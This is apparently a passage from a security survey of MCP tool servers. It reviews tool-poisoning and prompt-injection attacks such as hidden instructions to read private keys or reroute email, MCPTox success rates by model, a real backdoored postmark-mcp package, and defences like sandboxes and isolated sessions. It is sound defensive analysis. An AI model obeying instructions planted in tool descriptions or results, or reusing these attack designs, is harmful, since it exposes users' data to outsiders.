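Cursor displayed the whole call for approval. But the stolen messages came after a long run of spaces, which pushed them off the side of the window, and Cursor hid the scrollbar. The wrong phone number was still visible, so a careful user could have stopped the attack.

A malicious server can also put the instruction in the result when someone uses its tool. Zhao and colleagues describe a memo tool that saves the user's memo correctly and returns an instruction to email it to an outsider. A client that checks tool descriptions when the user connects the server would find nothing wrong.

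None of these accounts mentions a fix.

Some dishonest tool descriptions contain nothing that looks like an attack. A restaurant-booking tool could ask for the user's health details, supposedly because of allergies, and the model might supply them. Shen and colleagues include descriptions that present a tool as preferred or more secure so that the model picks it over its competitors. An honest company might well advertise its tool in the same way, so it is hard to write a rule against such descriptions.

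### MCPTox

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, made the first large test of tool poisoning. They took 353 tools from 45 real servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each of which added one poisoned tool to a server's real ones. They then gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tools it tried to call. The cases were of three kinds:

- The poisoned tool offers something the user asks for, such as the time, and its description contains an instruction to read a private file with another tool first. On average, 36.7% of these attacks succeeded.
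- The poisoned tool looks like a background security check, with a supposed rule that the model must read a private key before any file operation. The success rate was 26.7%.
- The description contains a supposed rule about another tool's parameters, for example that all email must go through a certain address. The success rate was 46.7%.

The last kind probably worked best because the model still made the call that the user wanted and changed only one detail.

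The average rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (70.9%) and Microsoft's Phi-4 (70.2%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 34.3%. Their makers have since replaced all of these models.

Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the model used a legitimate tool to do the damage. They recorded a failure if the model called the poisoned tool, because the user might notice a call to an unfamiliar tool. Such calls accounted for 18.9% of the failures. In many of these cases the model had still followed the attacker's instructions, so the success rates somewhat understate how easily the tool descriptions influenced models.

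Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. They have good evidence that reasoning increases vulnerability. Turning it on raised the rate for Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8% and had a similar effect on the three larger models in its family. Their evidence that size does is weaker. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest was less vulnerable than the second largest. Shaikh and Montaruli's results for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 show that a highly capable model can also be very resistant.

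Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in less than 3% of cases. Opus 4.8 refused 223 times in another test, which suggests that models have learned to recognise this kind of attack, though the two tests used different cases.

Wang and colleagues also moved instructions from an older benchmark, written for tool results, into tool descriptions, where almost none worked. The researchers suggest that a bare command in a description gives the model no reason to act at a particular moment, whereas their own cases specified when to act and why. A model's score on attacks in emails or web pages may therefore be a poor guide to its resistance to poisoned descriptions.

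### Twelve kinds of attack

Zhao and colleagues looked at whole servers and sorted attacks by the part of the server that contains them. Besides tools, an MCP server can offer resources, which are data such as files, and prompts, which are ready-made requests that the user can pick from a menu. The researchers built a malicious server for each of 12 kinds of attack and tested the servers with Claude Desktop, Cursor and a client they made from the open-source software fast-agent. They ran each attack 15 times on each of ten combinations of client and model, using five models in all.

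| Part of the server | Example | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Name and documentation | It poses as PayPal's official server | 94% |
| Configuration | Its launch settings give it access to the whole disk | 100% |
| Start-up code | It installs a backdoor when it starts | 100% |
| Tool description | It claims that its tool must check every other tool's output | 89.3% |
| Tool code | It copies the arguments to an outsider | 100% |
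| Tool result | It returns a phishing link | 100% |
| Resource description | It claims to offer expensive financial data for free | 66.7% |
| Resource code | It runs hidden code when someone opens a file | 100% |
| Resource content | It adds a false note that a security problem is solved | 67.8% |
| Prompt description | It persuades the user to enter personal details | Not measured |
| Prompt code | It runs hidden code when the user picks the prompt | 100% |
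| Prompt text | It adds an instruction to approve any code under review | 61.1% |

The examples illustrate each kind but are not always the exact attack tested. The tests of resources and prompts did not include Cursor. The last rate is the average of the six results the paper lists, although the paper gives 46.7%.

Five of the six perfect scores are for attacks that use code or settings the model never sees, so a better model would not have stopped them. These five scores mostly confirm that a program does what its author wrote once the user has installed it.

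The results for descriptions depended on the client as well as the model. With GPT-4o, the attack never worked in Cursor but always worked in fast-agent. When Zhao and colleagues gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt, its success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%, or one run in 15. The same prompt did little to protect the other models, since the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time with each of them in Cursor.

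Developers can't count on a framework to provide this kind of protection. Shaikh and Montaruli found success rates between 23% and 26% in nine of their frameworks, a spread that chance could easily explain.

### A malicious server in use

In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported a malicious MCP server that people were using. Companies use Postmark to send email, and someone unconnected with Postmark had published a server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software packages. The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. The publisher later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove it from computers where it was already installed.

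The model called the right tool with the right arguments, and the server's code added the extra recipient. This was not a prompt injection, so training the model against injections would not have helped.

There is much less evidence of poisoned descriptions outside research. NSA's guide has a chapter on real-world MCP problems, and its one detailed example of a poisoned description is Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration. An attacker who can get people to install a program may have little reason to try manipulating a model. Poisoned descriptions should be more attractive to the operator of a remote server, whose code can't access the user's computer.

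### Five questions about a server

"Can I trust this server?" combines five questions that have different answers:

- **Honesty:** does the operator mean well?
- **Identity:** is this the genuine server or an imitation?
- **Change:** is it still the server that the user approved?
- **Soundness:** does its code work as intended, without security flaws?
- **Authorship:** who wrote the data that it returns?

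The dishonest publisher of postmark-mcp released an imitation package and changed it after people had come to rely on it. The database server that TrendAI attacked had an honest operator, but a flaw in its code let a query escape read-only mode.

The WhatsApp server in Invariant Labs' demonstration was honest and genuine. Even if its code were also sound and never changed, it could still expose its user, as Willison points out, because anyone who knows the user's number can send a message containing an instruction. The server would correctly deliver that message to the model. GitHub's official server exposed its user in the same way when it returned a stranger's issue.

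### Predicting exposure from descriptions

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, tested whether someone can answer the authorship question without seeing a server's code or running it. Their program, MCPSec, receives only the names, descriptions and parameters of a server's tools. It works in two stages:

1. A language model, GPT-5.4, guesses where each tool gets its data and how the data reaches the tool's output. Ordinary code then joins these guesses into possible paths from an outsider to the context.
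2. The model rates each path by who can write the data, how much of the original text survives, whether the output has room for an instruction, and whether anything filters it. For each path it considers dangerous, it describes a possible attack.

The researchers tried MCPSec on 177 tools from 20 widely used servers, 12 of which came from the company behind the service. They built their own test attacks and confirmed that 95 of the tools could pass an outsider's instructions to the model. MCPSec had flagged 94 of those 95, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. A simpler agent that used the same model found 81.

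The simpler agent tended to treat whole operations as safe. For example, it dismissed a tool that fetches user profiles as an ordinary exchange with a trusted platform. MCPSec looked at the individual fields in the result, such as the biography, which users write themselves.

The 98.9% detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because MCPSec flagged 143 of the 177 tools, and flagging every tool would have caught all 95 with known flaws. Nobody can calculate the rate of false alarms, because the other 82 tools are not known to be safe. The researchers could not test some of them ethically or at reasonable cost. Evaluators who read the source code judged about a quarter of the predicted attacks implausible, usually because the tool returned only something like a number or a status code. A warning from MCPSec is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a tool, but it doesn't prove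 that the tool has a flaw.

"Vulnerable" here means that an outsider's text can reach the model in a usable form, whether or not the model would obey it. In one case the researchers also got an agent to obey. They asked it to summarise a web page, and text on the page got it to send login data, planted for the test, to an outside address through the official server for the Chrome browser. The researchers have reported these flaws and will publish the attacks after the developers fix the flaws.

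Of the 143 flagged tools, 132 passed on outside text without filtering it, and only six filtered it effectively. This is partly understandable, since a tool for reading messages has to return what people wrote. But many tools could return less. For example, a tool that only has to confirm an update does not need to include a description that somebody else wrote.

Because the method relies on the descriptions being truthful, it can reveal that an honest server will pass on strangers' text, but not that a server's operator is dishonest.

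### What can answer each question

| Question | What helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | The operator's record; review of the code | The operator may change their mind later |
| Identity | A registry that verifies publishers; signatures | A verified publisher can be dishonest |
| Change | A fixed version; a stored copy of the descriptions | A remote server's code can change unseen |
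| Soundness | Code review and security testing | Reviewers miss flaws, and some code is private |
| Authorship | A check of which fields outsiders can write; isolated sessions | The model still reads the outsiders' text |

A server's name is poor evidence of its identity because MCP does not guarantee that names are unique, and the current chapter on tools advises clients not to rely on them to tell servers apart. A registry can help if it checks who publishes each entry, but many hosting sites check very little. Zhao and colleagues found that even dedicated sites for MCP servers had no robust process for auditing what people uploaded.

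A signature lets a client verify who issued a tool description and that nobody altered it on the way. *AEGIS* (2026) cites two proposals of this kind, one for signed tool lists and another that ties tool definitions to OAuth. Either would make it harder to pose as PayPal, but a server's operator could still sign a poisoned description.

Trail of Bits recommends detecting changes through trust on first use, where the client stores the descriptions the user first approved and raises an alert when one differs. This would have exposed the swap in the WhatsApp attack. It does nothing if the first description was already poisoned, and users could learn to dismiss the alerts if harmless updates trigger them often. The client also has to keep the server program at a fixed version. Zhao and colleagues warn that many installation instructions make the client fetch the newest version at each launch,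 so the code that a user reviewed may not be the code that runs the next day.

Code review can address both honesty and soundness, but only if the code is available. Zhang and colleagues examined the 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry and found that 3,007 (16%) offered neither a package nor a link to source code. Reviewing a remote server's published code also doesn't prove that the operator runs that code.

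*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a proposed system, TRUSTDESC, that generates a new description from the tool's implementation, so the model never reads the operator's version. This would remove instructions that exist only in the description, but it would not help with servers whose code is private or with instructions in tool results.

Automatic scanners are a weaker substitute for review. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each kind of attack, and tried two popular scanners on them:

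- mcp-scan, from Invariant Labs, concentrates on tool descriptions and found four of the 120. It also has to start a server in order to scan it, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan is over.
- AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese company Tencent, has a language model read the code and settings. It found all ten servers with malicious start-up code but only four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50.

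In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, a simple filter for suspicious phrases did somewhat better on descriptions, rejecting 20 of the 45 attacks but also 7.2% of harmless descriptions. An attacker can hide the text in invisible characters or split it across several descriptions, each of which a scanner might pass. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) notes that an attack called ShareLock splits the text this way.

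It is also unclear who should do the checking. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, and the vendors rejected all five. A framework's developers can argue that the model should resist injections, and a model maker can argue that the user chose the server. Each argument has some merit, but if both are accepted, the user has to decide whether to trust the server, despite knowing the least about what a tool description can do.

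### How far limits can replace trust

Limiting what a tool server can access helps protect the user whatever the server's operator intends. For a server that runs on the user's computer, the NSA recommends using a sandbox and denying access to files and networks the server doesn't need. A backdoor in the start-up code would then have little to steal. The sandbox has to be in place before the first launch, because start-up code runs before the user has typed anything.

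The equivalent for the route through the model is an isolated session, in which the client connects only the servers that a task requires. Suppose a user has ten servers, one of them for email, and each independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest. If all ten share a session, any dishonest server puts the mailbox at risk, and the probability that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If the email server has its own session, the mailbox is at risk from a dishonest server only if the email server itself is dishonest, which has a probability of 1%.

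These figures are upper limits, because the model may refuse and the user may notice. They also assume that nothing carries over between sessions, which rules out a shared memory that the model writes to. They leave out strangers who email the user, though the model reads their text in either arrangement. Isolation still limits what those strangers can do, since an injected instruction in an email can't use the other nine servers' tools.

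However, many useful tasks need several servers at once. Someone who wants an assistant to copy a date from an email to a calendar has to connect both. The NSA suggests a compromise that separates tools by how sensitive their data is, keeping tools for public data, such as the weather, apart from tools that handle health or financial records. The assistant could then use email and calendar together, but a stranger's weather server would never share a context with either.

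Labels like those in FIDES could allow finer control, but only if the client also labelled tool descriptions from unknown servers as untrusted. The planning model has to read those descriptions to plan, so its context would then be untrusted from the start and the policies would block every consequential action. In practice, a user of such a system has to vouch for the descriptions or leave the server out.

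Limits can't protect the data that a server needs for its own job. An email server has to read the emails it sends, and a sandbox can't stop it from keeping copies if it can also send them out. Limits also can't make a server's answers true. Even a completely isolated weather server can return a false forecast.

Rehberger's advice is therefore right for the way most people connect servers, with everything in one session and local programs running without restrictions. With a sandbox and separate sessions, a user no longer has to trust every server with everything, but still has to trust each one with the data it handles and the results it returns. That was enough for postmark-mcp to steal email. Its only job was to send email, and it sent the stolen copies through Postmark's own service by adding a recipient, so even a strict list of permitted sites would not have blocked them. Users who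 had stayed on version 1.0.15 or installed the server that Postmark itself published would have been safe.
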